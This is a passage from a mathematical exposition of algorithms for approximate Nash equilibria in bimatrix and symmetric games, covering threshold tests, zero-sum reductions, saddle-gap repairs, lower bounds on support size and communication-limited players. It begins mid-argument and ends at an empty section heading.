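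The threshold comes from balancing the guarantees of these steps. With a threshold t, the average shortfalls are below 1 − t, and the same argument finds a row where both shortfalls are below 2(1 − t). Steps 2 and 3 then guarantee t and step 4 guarantees 2(1 − t), which are equal at t = 2/3. In a win-lose game, where every payoff is 0 or 1, a threshold of 1/2 is enough. Each player gets 1 in column j with probability above 1/2, so some row gives both players 1, and that cell is an exact equilibrium.

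Czumaj and colleagues give a game in which step 2 is as bad as its bound:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0.9 |
| Row 2 | 2/3, 0 | 0.9, 2/3 |

Both values are 2/3, and the low-value profile is row 2 with column 1, where the column player earns 0 but could earn 2/3. Rescaling the payoffs first fixes this. After we subtract the column minima of R and the row minima of C and divide by 2/3, both values fall to 3/23. The low-value profile is then an exact equilibrium, in which row 1 and column 2 each have probability 20/23.

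### One zero-sum game and a search over cells

Kontogiannis and Spirakis had reached 2/3 earlier with the difference game (R − C, C − R). Their method looks for a cell that gives both players a payoff of at least 1/3. Any such cell is a 2/3-well-supported equilibrium. If there is none, the method solves the difference game and returns its solution (x, y).

To see why this works, let i be a row that x uses and k a best response to y in the original game. Both x and y are optimal in the difference game, so row i does at least as well there as row k:

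(Ry)ᵢ − (Cy)ᵢ ≥ (Ry)ₖ − (Cy)ₖ.

Row i's shortfall from the best response, (Ry)ₖ − (Ry)ᵢ, is therefore at most (Cy)ₖ − (Cy)ᵢ. Because payoffs are nonnegative, the shortfall is at most (Cy)ₖ and also at most (Ry)ₖ, so twice the shortfall is at most (Ry)ₖ + (Cy)ₖ. In every cell, one of the two payoffs is below 1/3 and the other is at most 1, so this sum is below 4/3 and the shortfall is below 2/3. The same reasoning applies to the columns.

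This method solves one linear program instead of two, but it searches the whole table, while the method of Czumaj and colleagues searches a single column.

Both methods do badly on this game:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.33, 1 | 1, 0.33 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0.33 | 0.33, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

No cell gives both players 1/3. The value v_r is 0.665, just under the threshold, and y* plays both columns equally. Row 3 holds the column player to 0, so the low-value profile combines row 3 with y*. The row player earns 0 but could earn 0.665. Row 3 with an equal mix of the columns also solves the difference game, so the method of Kontogiannis and Spirakis can return the same pair. Rescaling leaves the low-value profile unchanged, because row 3 still gives both players 0.

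### Shifting probability and matching pennies

Fearnley and colleagues got below 2/3 by combining two repairs, both of which this game illustrates. For the first, suppose row 2 is missing. The equal mix of columns still solves the difference game, and row 1 still earns 0.665 against it. But the column player can move all its probability from column 2, where row 1 earns 1, to column 1, where row 1 earns 0.33. Row 3's payoff stays at 0 and the best-response payoff falls to 0.33, which roughly halves the error.

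With row 2 present, this shift fails, because whatever lowers row 1's payoff raises row 2's. But the first two rows and the two columns then resemble matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. If both players mix equally over these actions, each earns 0.665 whatever they choose, and the two mixed strategies form an exact equilibrium.

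Fearnley and colleagues return the best of three results: the best single cell, the best pair of strategies that use two actions each, and the solution of the difference game after the linear programs above have improved its probabilities. Their proof shows that every bad case looks like the example. Suppose no cell has an error below 2/3 − z, for small z, and a row earns close to 2/3 against y. The column player then also earns close to 2/3 in that row. Since no cell gives both players much more than 1/3, y must put about half its probability on columns that give the row player about 1 and the column player about 1/3, and about half on columns that do the reverse. The column player can shift probability from the first group to the second. This creates a large error in another row only if that row has the opposite pattern, and then the two rows contain a matching-pennies game that the search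 over pairs would have found.

A computer grid search over z and the amount of probability to shift showed that z = 0.0059 is possible, which gives a guarantee of about 0.6608. The proof is long for such a small gain. Kontogiannis and Spirakis had claimed 0.6583 in an early version of their work but withdrew the claim.

Czumaj and colleagues applied the same two ideas to their own algorithm and reached 0.6528. They replace 2/3 with 2/3 − z and change only step 4. At that point x* and j pay both players about 2/3, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

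1. Split the rows of x* into a good group, which earns the row player at least 1/3 + z against j, and a bad group, which earns less. Drop the bad group and rescale the rest to get a strategy x_b.
2. If j still pays the column player at least 1/3 + z against x_b, return (x_b, j). Every action in use then earns at least 1/3 + z.
3. Otherwise find a best response j′ to x_b. If some row of x* forms a cell with j or j′ that has error at most 2/3 − z, return that cell.
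4. Otherwise pick one good row and one bad row, and let both players mix almost equally, the row player over these rows and the column player over j and j′.

The last step finds the payoffs one by one. No row pays both players more than 1/3 + z in column j, so the good rows must pay the row player about 1 and the column player about 1/3 there, while the bad rows pay them about 1/3 and 1. Against x_b, column j pays the column player too much less than a best response does, so column j′ must pay the column player about 1 in the good rows. No cell in column j′ pays both players well, so the row player gets at most about 1/3 in those rows. But x* guarantees the row player about 2/3 against every column, so the bad rows must pay the row player about 1 in column j′.

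| | Column j | Column j′ |
|---|---|---|
| Good rows | about 1, about 1/3 | at most about 1/3, about 1 |
| Bad rows | about 1/3, about 1 | about 1, unknown |

With equal mixing, each action earns at least about 1/2. As z grows, these approximations loosen, and the error of the last step rises from 1/2 to

1 − (1 − 39z + 360z²)/(2 − 33z − 117z²).

It meets 2/3 − z at z ≈ 0.0139, where both are 0.6528.

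### An algorithm that reaches 1/2

*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) improves on this with a simpler algorithm that also starts from (R, −R) and (−C, C). The algorithm takes an accuracy parameter δ > 0 and computes κ = ⌈2 ln(1/δ)/δ²⌉.

1. Solve (R, −R) and (−C, C). If v_c is larger than v_r, swap the roles of the players.
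2. Case (a): if v_r ≤ 1/2, return the low-value profile (x̂, y*).
3. Case (b): otherwise look for a strategy x′ that uses only rows of x* and holds every column to at most 1/2. If there is one, return (x′, y*).
4. Case (c): otherwise go through all pairs of strategies whose probabilities are multiples of 1/κ, and return one with error at most 1/2 + δ.

Case (a) is the cap argument again, with no action earning more than 1/2.

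Case (b) extends step 3 of the 2/3 algorithm, which tested only x* itself. Every row of x* is a best response to y*, so the row player can redistribute probability among these rows freely without any error. Deligkas and colleagues use this freedom to hold the column player down. Finding x′ is a linear program:

minimise w
subject to Σᵢ x′ᵢCᵢⱼ ≤ w for every column j,
where x′ is a mixed strategy that uses only rows of x*.

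If the smallest w is at most 1/2, the column player's best response earns at most 1/2, so none of the column player's actions has an error above 1/2.

In case (c), consider the smaller game in which the row player may use only the rows that x* uses and the column player may use every column. The row player can guarantee more than 1/2 by playing x*. The column player can also guarantee more than 1/2. Because case (b) failed, no mixture of these rows keeps the column player's payoff from every column at or below 1/2, so by the minimax theorem the column player has a strategy that gives more than 1/2 against all of them. An exact equilibrium gives each player at least what that player can guarantee, so every equilibrium of the smaller game gives both players more than 1/2. Such an equilibrium may not be an equilibrium of the full game, since the row player may prefer a row that x* doesn't use.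 But no row gives more than 1, and every action used in the equilibrium gives more than 1/2, so the equilibrium's error in the full game is below 1/2.

Nobody knows how to compute that equilibrium quickly, so the algorithm looks for an approximation of it with few actions. Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński (2014) proved that one exists in *Approximate well-supported Nash equilibria in symmetric bimatrix games*. Suppose each player draws κ actions at random from their equilibrium strategy and plays each draw with equal probability. Every drawn row earns the full equilibrium payoff against the original column strategy. Against the sampled columns, its payoff is an average of κ independent draws, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that this average falls more than δ below its mean is at most e^(−2κδ²). The same bound applies to the drawn columns, so the probability that any of the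 2κ drawn actions falls that far is at most 2κ·e^(−2κδ²), which is below 1 for this κ. So with positive probability every drawn action earns more than 1/2 − δ, which means at least one such pair of strategies exists.

κ does not depend on the number of actions n, because the argument needs a lower bound only for the payoffs of the drawn actions and uses 1 as the upper bound. An argument that also had to keep the payoffs of all n rows close to their original values would need a sample size that grows like log n.

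In the three-row game, v_r = 0.665 rules out case (a). For any mixture of rows 1 and 2, one of the columns gives the column player at least 0.665, so case (b) fails too. The search in case (c) can then find the strategies in which the row player mixes rows 1 and 2 equally and the column player mixes the two columns equally. Lists of two actions are enough here, so it makes sense to try short lists first.

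In general, the search takes far too long to run. Its running time is polynomial for any fixed δ, but the exponent grows like ln(1/δ)/δ². The guarantee improves on 0.6528 only if δ is below 0.1528, which makes κ at least 161. If x* uses 100 rows, there are more than 10⁷⁰ ways to choose 161 of them with repetition. Cases (a) and (b) together need only three linear programs and guarantee exactly 1/2, so one can try them first and use the 0.6528 algorithm if both fail.

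The guarantee stops at 1/2 because replacing the threshold 1/2 with t would guarantee t in cases (a) and (b) but only 1 − t + δ in case (c). Deligkas and colleagues conjecture that polynomial-time algorithms can do better, but they add that shifting probability also has a natural limit at 1/2 and that a lower guarantee will take new ideas. In October 2026, Jaillet and Farina still listed 1/2 as the best guarantee for general games.

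Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński had already obtained 1/2 + δ in 2014 for symmetric games, where C is the transpose of R. Such a game has an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy and get the same payoff. If that payoff is at most 1/2, a linear program finds a strategy that limits the opponent's payoff to 1/2. If it is higher, the sampling argument applies. An equilibrium of a general game may give one player 0.9 and the other 0.1, and then neither argument applies. Case (b) handles such games.

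### A result of one kind or the other

Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński (2017) observed that if the threshold is 1/2 instead of 0.382, the bounds for the two profiles give different kinds of guarantee. If v_r ≤ 1/2, the low-value profile is a 1/2-well-supported equilibrium. Otherwise, the high-value profile is a 1/3-Nash equilibrium. The algorithm solves two linear programs and computes two best responses.

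Which kind of equilibrium the user gets depends on the game. Jaillet and Farina point out that the theorem therefore does not give a 1/3-Nash equilibrium for every game, because a 1/2-well-supported equilibrium may have a regret of 1/2. When the result appeared, each of its two guarantees was better than the best unconditional one of its kind, 0.3393 for ordinary equilibria and 0.6528 for well-supported ones. Li and Li have since gone below 1/3 for ordinary equilibria in every game, and the algorithm of Deligkas and colleagues comes as close to 1/2 as desired for well-supported ones, so the theorem's remaining advantage is speed.

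Moving the threshold trades one guarantee against the other:

| Threshold | Well-supported error if v_r is at or below it | Regret if v_r is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.309 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.250 |

With a threshold of 0.552, for example, the high-value profile matches Li and Li's guarantee, and the low-value profile is still well-supported with an error well below 0.6528.

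### Symmetric payoff matrices

The same 2017 paper gives a guarantee of exactly 1/2, without a search, for games in which both payoff matrices are symmetric (Rᵢⱼ = Rⱼᵢ and Cᵢⱼ = Cⱼᵢ). A symmetric game is instead one where C is the transpose of R. The two friends' game has symmetric payoff matrices but is not a symmetric game, because one friend prefers the concert and the other the match.

The proof uses the reversed games, in which u_R is the payoff that the column player can guarantee the row player. If R is symmetric, then u_R = v_r. To see this, note that the row strategy x* earns at least v_r against every column. Since R equals its transpose, every row earns at least v_r against x* used as a column strategy, so u_R is at least v_r. The same argument with the players' roles swapped shows that v_r is at least u_R. Similarly, u_C = v_c if C is symmetric.

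These equalities satisfy the condition from the reversed games, u_R ≥ v_r and u_C ≥ v_c, so a 1/2-well-supported equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time. The column player uses y* if v_r ≤ 1/2 and copies x* otherwise, and the row player uses x̂ if v_c ≤ 1/2 and copies ŷ otherwise. Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński prove that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when both matrices are symmetric.

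### How many actions the players need

For ordinary equilibria, two rows and one column are enough for a regret of 1/2. *Polylogarithmic Supports are required for Approximate Well-Supported Nash Equilibria below 2/3* (Anbalagan, Norin and colleagues, 2013) shows that well-supported equilibria need larger supports. For any error below 1, some games have no approximate well-supported equilibrium in which each player uses at most two actions. For any error below 2/3, some games with n actions per player require supports of at least about the cube root of log n. Supports of order log n/ε² are enough for any error ε, because sampling that many actions from an exact equilibrium keeps all n payoffs close to their original values.

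*Large Supports are required for Well-Supported Nash Equilibria* (Anbalagan, Huang and colleagues, 2015) then showed that for any number k and any error ε below 1, there is a win-lose game in which every ε-well-supported equilibrium has a support with more than k actions. Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński cite the two papers for a polylogarithmic bound at every error below 1, but the 2015 result shows only that no fixed number of actions is enough.

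The proof represents the game as a directed graph whose vertices are the rows and columns. An arrow leads from each action to every opposing action it wins against, meaning that it earns 1. Suppose that for any k rows, some column wins against all of them, and the same holds with the roles reversed. If both players use at most k actions, each then has a response that earns 1. An error below 1 therefore requires every action in use to earn more than 0, so each must win against at least one of the opponent's actions in use. Following these arrows eventually leads back to an earlier action, which gives a cycle through at most 2k vertices. If the graph has no cycle that short, the game has no equilibrium with error below 1 in which both players use at most k actions.

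It remains to find graphs with no short cycles in which, for any small set of vertices, some vertex has arrows to all of them. Daskalakis and colleagues had conjectured that no such graphs exist, and their early guarantee of 5/6 for well-supported equilibria depended on that conjecture. Anbalagan and colleagues build such graphs from a number theory theorem that John Haight proved in 1973. For every k, there is a number q and a set Y of remainders modulo q such that every remainder is a difference of two members of Y, but no k members, repeats allowed, add up to 0. The vertices are the remainders, with an arrow from a to b when a − b is in Y. For any a and b, the difference a − b equals y₁ − y₂ for some y₁ and y₂ in Y, so the vertex a + y₂ equals b + y₁ and has arrows to both a and b. The differences around a cycle add up to 0, so going repeatedly around a cycle whose length divides k would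 give k members of Y with sum 0. Choosing k divisible by every small number therefore rules out all short cycles. A further step extends the property from pairs to larger sets.

This limits any algorithm that searches only small supports. Case (c) of the algorithm of Deligkas and colleagues, which searches supports of at most κ actions, is consistent with this limit because the algorithm reaches case (c) only if the linear programs have failed. In a game that has no well-supported equilibrium with supports that small, case (a) or (b) must succeed, and the strategies they return can use any number of actions.

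## Symmetric games and repeated threshold tests

The methods described so far run one threshold test and use the result to choose which profile to return. In October 2026 Ashkan Soleymani, with Jaillet and Farina, published an algorithm for symmetric games that runs a series of these tests. Its only optimisation step is solving zero-sum games. It guarantees a regret of at most 0.3 within 13 rounds, and the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.2929 as the number of rounds grows.

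### One strategy and one regret

A symmetric game has the form (A, Aᵀ), so a player who chooses i against an opponent who chooses j earns Aᵢⱼ in either role.

Suppose both players use the same strategy p. The column player then earns (Ap)ⱼ from column j, exactly what the row player earns from row j. Both players have the same regret,

Reg(p) = maxᵢ (Ap)ᵢ − pᵀAp,

so an algorithm has to find only one strategy and control only one number.

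The difficulty is that changing p changes both players' strategies. In the high-value profile, the row player could move towards a best response while the column player's strategy stayed fixed. Here the column player makes the same move, so a row that earned little against the old p may earn 1 against the strategies to which p now gives more weight.

This section uses the hawk–dove game as its example. Two players compete for a resource, and each can fight for it (hawk) or give way (dove). The table gives the row player's payoff.

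| Own action | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 1 |
| Dove | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the opponent plays hawk with probability q, a hawk earns 1 − q and a dove earns 0.6 − 0.3q. These payoffs are equal at q = 4/7. If both players play hawk with this probability, neither has any regret and each earns 3/7.

### The first test: the smallest gap between cap and floor

Regret is hard to minimise because it contains the product pᵀAp. Replacing this product with a lower bound removes the difficulty. If both players use x, no action earns more than maxᵢ (Ax)ᵢ, which is the cap. Against column j, x earns (xᵀA)ⱼ, so against any opponent at all it earns at least minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ, which is the floor. The gap between the two is

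maxᵢ (Ax)ᵢ − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ.

Finding the strategy with the smallest gap is a linear program:

minimise s − t
subject to (Ax)ᵢ ≤ s for every i, (xᵀA)ⱼ ≥ t for every j,
where x is a mixed strategy.

Soleymani, Jaillet and Farina state the same problem as a zero-sum game, which they call the saddle-gap game. The maximising player picks an ordered pair of actions (i, j), the minimising player picks one action k, and the payoff is Aᵢₖ − Aₖⱼ. If k is drawn from the mixed strategy x, the pair (i, j) earns (Ax)ᵢ − (xᵀA)ⱼ on average, and the best pair earns exactly the gap. The value v of this game is therefore the smallest possible gap. The game's payoff matrix has n² rows, or a million when n = 1,000, while the linear program above needs only 2n inequalities besides those that make x a mixed strategy.

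The first test compares v with the target ε. If v ≤ ε, both players use x. Regret is at most cap minus floor, so Reg(x) ≤ v ≤ ε, and (x, x) is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

In the hawk–dove game, let x play hawk with probability q. It earns 0.3(1 − q) against a hawk and 0.6 + 0.4q against a dove, so the floor is always 0.3(1 − q). For q up to 4/7 the cap is the hawk's payoff 1 − q, and the gap is 0.7(1 − q), which falls to 0.3 at q = 4/7. From there on the cap is the dove's payoff, and the gap is

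0.6 − 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3

whatever q is. So v = 0.3, and every hawk probability from 4/7 to 1 attains it. The true regret over the same range is q(0.7q − 0.4), because only the hawk's share of the strategy falls short of the best response. It is 0 at q = 4/7 and 0.3 at q = 1, where both players always fight and earn nothing although a dove would have earned 0.3.

The gap does not distinguish these strategies. A solver that uses the simplex method returns an endpoint of the optimal range, so it finds either the exact equilibrium or the worst strategy in the range. Rescaling settles the matter here. It changes both players' payoffs in the same way, so the game stays symmetric, and the hawk–dove matrix becomes

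| Own action | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 1 |
| Dove | 0.75 | 0 |

The smallest gap is now 3/28 ≈ 0.107 (0.043 in the original units), attained only at q = 4/7. Adding a third action that earns 0 against every column would make the column minima 0 and leave the original matrix unscaled, so a program should compute Reg(x) as well as v.

### What a large gap guarantees

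When v is above ε, the useful strategy comes from the other side of the saddle-gap game. Let σ be an optimal mixed strategy for the player who names pairs. Write a for the distribution of the first action in the pair and b for the distribution of the second. Since σ secures v against every action k,

(aᵀA)ₖ − (Ab)ₖ ≥ v for every k.

Payoffs are nonnegative, so dropping (Ab)ₖ leaves (aᵀA)ₖ ≥ v. The strategy a earns at least v against every column.

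It earns even more against itself. Averaging the inequality over k drawn from a, and then over k drawn from b, gives

aᵀAa − aᵀAb ≥ v and aᵀAb − bᵀAb ≥ v.

Adding the two inequalities cancels aᵀAb, so aᵀAa ≥ 2v + bᵀAb ≥ 2v. No best response earns more than 1, so Reg(a) ≤ 1 − 2v. The same inequality implies v ≤ 1/2.

The regret of x is at most v and that of a is at most 1 − 2v. The smaller of these bounds is largest at v = 1/3, where both equal 1/3. Solving one linear program and returning the better of (x, x) and (a, a) therefore already guarantees a regret of at most 1/3 in every symmetric game.

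In the hawk–dove game, a is always dove, which earns v = 0.3 against a hawk and 2v = 0.6 against another dove, and has a regret of 0.4. If we replace 0.3 and 0.6 with 1/3 and 2/3, then v = 1/3 and always playing dove has a regret of 1/3. Always playing hawk, which is again an optimal x, has the same regret, so choosing one of these two candidates cannot guarantee a regret below 1/3.

Kontogiannis and Spirakis reached an approximation of 1/3 + δ for symmetric games in 2011, for any δ > 0, and nobody improved on it until 2026. They wrote the equilibrium problem as a quadratic program, which contains products of unknowns, and looked for an approximate stationary point, where no small change improves the objective to first order. The stationary point need not be a good equilibrium, but it can be used to find a strategy that is.

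Semidefinite programming gives another way to reach 1/3. It extends linear programming by requiring a matrix of unknowns to have no negative eigenvalue. *Semidefinite Programming and Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2017) replaces each product of two probabilities with a separate unknown and collects these unknowns in one matrix. If the solution has rank 1, the unknowns equal the products, and the probabilities form an exact equilibrium. A solution of rank 2 yields strategies with a regret of at most 5/11 in any game and 1/3 in a symmetric one. Ahmadi and Zhang knew of no polynomial-time method that always finds a solution of rank 2, but their heuristics often found one, with regrets that averaged about 0.001.

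### The second test and a single repair

To get below 1/3, an algorithm must improve a when v is slightly above the target. Mixing in a best response r to a raises what the players earn against a, but it can also raise the cap, because some other row may earn 1 against r. The algorithm therefore uses the second threshold test to find a safer strategy to mix in.

Fix a target ε and a weight α between 0 and 1. The algorithm with one repair is:

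1. Solve the saddle-gap game. If v ≤ ε, return (x, x).
2. If Reg(a) ≤ ε, return (a, a).
3. Let B be the set of actions that earn within αε/(1 − α) of a best response against a.
4. Solve the zero-sum game whose matrix is A restricted to the rows and columns in B. Let ρ be its value.
5. If ρ ≥ 1 − ε, return (w, w), where w is the maximin strategy of the restricted game.
6. Otherwise let z be its minimax strategy and return (p, p) with p = (1 − α)a + αz.

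Step 5 is correct because w earns at least 1 − ε against every action in B and uses only those actions, so it earns at least 1 − ε against itself. No deviation in the full game earns more than 1, so actions outside B may earn more than w, but by at most ε.

Here is a game in which this happens:

| Own action | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
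| Action 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If both players choose action 3, each earns 1, so this is an exact equilibrium. The first test misses it because action 3 would earn 0 against action 2, which makes its gap 1. Always playing action 2 gives the smallest gap, 1/3. Here a is action 1, with a regret of 1/3. B contains only action 3, since no other action is close to a best response to a. The restricted game has a single cell with payoff 1, and step 5 returns the equilibrium.

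If ρ is low, the strategy z holds every action in B to less than 1 − ε. Call the best-response payoff against a M, and consider what an action can earn against p. An action in B earns at most M against a and 1 − ε against z, so its payoff is at most

(1 − α)M + α(1 − ε).

An action outside B may earn 1 against z, but it earns less than M − αε/(1 − α) against a. Its payoff is below

(1 − α)(M − αε/(1 − α)) + α = (1 − α)M + α(1 − ε).

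The width αε/(1 − α) in step 3 is chosen so that the two bounds agree. A wider set would contain worse responses to a, and a narrower one would leave out actions that can profit from z.

What p earns against itself has four parts, depending on whether each player draws from a or from z:

pᵀAp = (1 − α)²aᵀAa + α(1 − α)(aᵀAz + zᵀAa) + α²zᵀAz.

Each part has a floor. The first test guarantees that a earns at least ε against z, as against everything else. Since z uses only actions in B, it earns at least M − αε/(1 − α) against a. The last term is at least 0. Hence

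pᵀAp ≥ (1 − α)²aᵀAa + α(1 − α)(ε + M) − α²ε.

Subtracting this from the cap leaves (1 − α)²M from the terms with M, and

Reg(p) ≤ (1 − α)²(M − aᵀAa) + α(1 − ε) + α²ε − α(1 − α)ε.

The difference M − aᵀAa is the regret of a, which is at most 1 − 2ε because v is above ε. With this the right side simplifies to

1 − α + α² − 2ε(1 − α).

It equals the target ε when

ε = (1 − α + α²)/(3 − 2α).

At α = 0 this is 1/3. Its derivative has the same sign as −1 + 6α − 2α², so it falls until α = (3 − √7)/2 ≈ 0.177, where the guarantee is √7/2 − 1 ≈ 0.3229.

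Both zero-sum games are necessary for this improvement. If the proof ignored that a earns at least ε against z, the guarantee would be

(1 − α + α²)/(3 − 3α + α²),

which is never below 1/3, because three times the numerator exceeds the denominator by 2α². Mixing in a single best response r, without solving the restricted game, leads to exactly the same expression.

The hawk–dove game with payoffs 1/3 and 2/3 illustrates the repair. Its gap and the regret of always playing dove are both 1/3, which is above 0.3229. Against a dove, a hawk earns 1 and a dove earns 2/3, so with a width of 0.07 the set B contains only hawk. Two hawks earn 0, so the restricted game has value 0, and the algorithm mixes in hawk with probability 0.177. A hawk then earns 0.823 and a dove 0.608, and the regret falls from 1/3 to 0.177. The guarantee is much weaker than this because it also covers games in which a row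 in B earns 1 − ε against z while z earns 0 against itself.

### Repeating the repair

After a repair, p still plays a with probability 1 − α, so it earns at least (1 − α)ε against every column. This remaining guarantee can support another repair, so Soleymani, Jaillet and Farina replace the single repair with up to K smaller ones. In round t, they check whether the regret of the current strategy pₜ is at most ε, form the set B of near-best responses to pₜ, solve the restricted game, and either stop with its maximin strategy or mix in its minimax strategy zₜ.

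The analysis follows two numbers. Rₜ is an upper bound on the regret of pₜ, and Lₜ is a lower bound on what pₜ earns against every column. They start at R₀ = 1 − 2ε and L₀ = ε. The calculation for a single repair applies unchanged with Rₜ in place of the regret of a and Lₜ in place of the floor ε, and gives

Rₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)²Rₜ + αₜ(1 − ε) + αₜ²ε − αₜ(1 − αₜ)Lₜ,
Lₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)Lₜ.

The weights are αₜ = 1/(m + t) for a whole number m ≥ 2, so the first repair has weight 1/m and later ones slightly less. The width of the near-best set in round t is then ε/(m + t − 1). With these weights pₜ is a plain average, in which a counts m − 1 times and each of the strategies z₀, …, zₜ₋₁ counts once. The share of a is (m − 1)/(m + t − 1), and so

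Lₜ = ε(m − 1)/(m + t − 1).

Multiplying the recurrence for Rₜ₊₁ by (m + t)² and inserting this formula gives

(m + t)²Rₜ₊₁ = (m + t − 1)²Rₜ + (m + t) − ε(2m + t − 2).

The first term on the right has the same form as the left side one round earlier. Adding up the equations for t = 0 to K − 1 therefore cancels all the intermediate regrets:

(m + K − 1)²R_K = (m − 1)²(1 − 2ε) + Km + K(K − 1)/2 − ε(K(2m − 2) + K(K − 1)/2).

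The algorithm needs R_K = ε. Solving for ε gives the guarantee

ε(K, m) = (2m² + 2(K − 2)m + K(K − 1) + 2) / (6m² + (8K − 12)m + 3(K − 1)(K − 2)).

For K = 13 and m = 14 this is 858/2860 = 3/10. If all 13 repairs take place, the final strategy puts probability 1/2 on a and 1/26 on each of the 13 strategies they added. With these weights, at least 13 repairs are needed to reach 0.3.

| Repairs K | Best m | Guarantee |
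|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.3333 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.3229 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.3167 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.3125 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.3075 |
| 13 | 14 | 0.3000 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.2950 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.2940 |

Five repairs are enough to get below the guarantees for general games. Li and Li's guarantee is 0.30954, and Tang, Ding and Fang (2026), in *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier*, credit a later 0.30919 to Davit Gondauri. The repairs take little computation, since each one solves a single zero-sum game with at most n actions per player.

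For the limit, let K grow and keep m close to cK. The guarantee then approaches

(2c² + 2c + 1)/(6c² + 8c + 3).

Its derivative has the sign of 4c² − 2, so the best ratio is c = 1/√2, and the guarantee tends to 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.2929. The distance from this limit shrinks roughly as 1/K, so the number of repairs needed to reach a target of 0.2929 + δ does not depend on the size of the game.

The original hawk–dove game lies exactly at the threshold for 13 repairs. Its gap of 0.3 equals ε, so the algorithm stops at the first test. If the solver returns x = always hawk, the regret is 0.3 and the guarantee is tight. With K = 50 and m = 40 the target is 0.295, so the first test fails and the algorithm starts from always dove, which has a regret of 0.4. Hawk is the only near-best response in every round, and two hawks earn 0, so each round mixes in a little more hawk. After t rounds the hawk probability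 is t/(39 + t), and the regret at hawk probability q is (1 − q)(0.4 − 0.7q). The regret is 0.304 after four rounds and 0.284 after five, when the algorithm stops with a hawk probability of 5/44. This is far below the equilibrium's 4/7 because the repairs end as soon as the regret is below the target. A program could continue and keep the best strategy it has seen.

Other weights may lower the limit. The repairs also use only a, the distribution of the first action in each pair. Soleymani, Jaillet and Farina suggest that using the full distribution σ over pairs might allow a better guarantee.

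### Other classes of games

Any game becomes symmetric if a fair coin decides which player takes which role, but the guarantee for the symmetric game does not give an equally good one for the original. An action in the new game is a row and a column, and each player uses the one their role requires. If both players use a strategy p that draws rows from x and columns from y, then Reg(p) is the average of the row and column players' regrets at (x, y) in the original game. When that average is 0.2929, one player's regret can be as high as 0.586 if the other's is zero, which is worse than the 1/2 guaranteed by the simple three-step algorithm.

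Some symmetric games allow a much lower regret than 0.2929, and the ordinary value v_r of (A, −A) is enough to find it. Gondauri (2026), in *A One-Saddle 1/5 Approximation Algorithm for Common-Kernel Bimatrix Games*, studies the games in which

1 ≤ 2Aᵢⱼ + Aⱼᵢ ≤ 2 for all actions i and j.

Averaging the left inequality over i and j drawn from the same strategy p gives 3pᵀAp ≥ 1, so every strategy earns at least 1/3 against itself. If both players use the minimax strategy y*, no action earns more than v_r against it, so the regret is at most v_r − 1/3. If both use the maximin strategy x*, each earns at least v_r. Averaging the right inequality over j drawn from x* shows that twice the payoff of action i against x*, plus the payoff of x* against i, is at most 2. The second payoff is at least v_r, so no action earns more than 1 − v_r/2 against x*, and the regret is at most 1 − 3v_r/2. Both bounds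 equal 1/5 when v_r = 8/15. Gondauri instead solves the game with matrix 3A − 1, whose value is v = 3v_r − 1, so the bounds become v/3 and (1 − v)/2.

The condition depends on the scale of the payoffs. Replacing every payoff Aᵢⱼ of an arbitrary symmetric game by (1 + Aᵢⱼ)/3 produces a game that satisfies it and has the same equilibria. But this divides every regret by 3, so a regret of 1/5 in the new game is a regret of 3/5 in the old one. The result is useful for games that already satisfy the condition, or nearly do. If every payoff is within η of the corresponding payoff in a game that satisfies the condition, Gondauri's method guarantees a regret of at most 1/5 + 2η.

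Repeated repairs also help in games with many players. The older method for N players adds the players one at a time. It fixes an action for the new player, finds an approximate equilibrium with regret g among the others, and has the new player play the fixed action with probability 1/(2 − g) and a best response otherwise. The regret is then at most 1/(2 − g). A single player can choose the best action and has no regret, so the bound is 1/2 for two players, 2/3 for three and 1 − 1/N for N.

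Tang and colleagues lower this to 1 − σ/N, for any fixed σ below about 1.5867 and any N above a cutoff that depends on σ. Each round of their algorithm solves a linear program for a small change in everyone's strategies that would reduce the largest regret. If the reduction exceeds a threshold, the players make the change. Otherwise, each player mixes in a deviation given by the program's dual, which plays the role of the minimax strategy in a symmetric game. The algorithm records how much each player has gained from these repairs and gives players who have gained more a smaller share of the next one. A repair may temporarily raise the largest regret, so the proof of termination tracks a combination of the regret and the recorded gains.

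## Players who know only their own payoffs

Nearly all the algorithms so far need both payoff matrices in one place. Two firms that set prices know their own costs and margins but usually not each other's. If each has a thousand possible prices, one firm would have to send the other a million payoffs. Goldberg and Pastink asked how good an approximate equilibrium such players can find if each computes alone and they exchange only a few bits.

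In this model, the row player knows only R and the column player only C, both n × n payoff matrices. In each round, each player may send the other one bit, and both may compute between rounds. At the end, the row player chooses a mixed strategy x and the column player a mixed strategy y. Protocols are compared by the number of rounds they use. On the order of n² rounds always suffice, because one player can send a rounded copy of their matrix. The other can then run any algorithm, including Li and Li's, which guarantees 0.30954, and send back a strategy.

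Finding an exact equilibrium can require that much communication. In the patrol and smuggler game, the patrol's equilibrium strategy (2/7, 5/7) depends only on the smuggler's payoffs, because the patrol has to make both routes equally good for the smuggler. If a larger game has only one equilibrium and both players use every action in it, then all n² of one player's payoffs affect the other's strategy. Finding an approximate equilibrium can require much less communication.

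### One message or none

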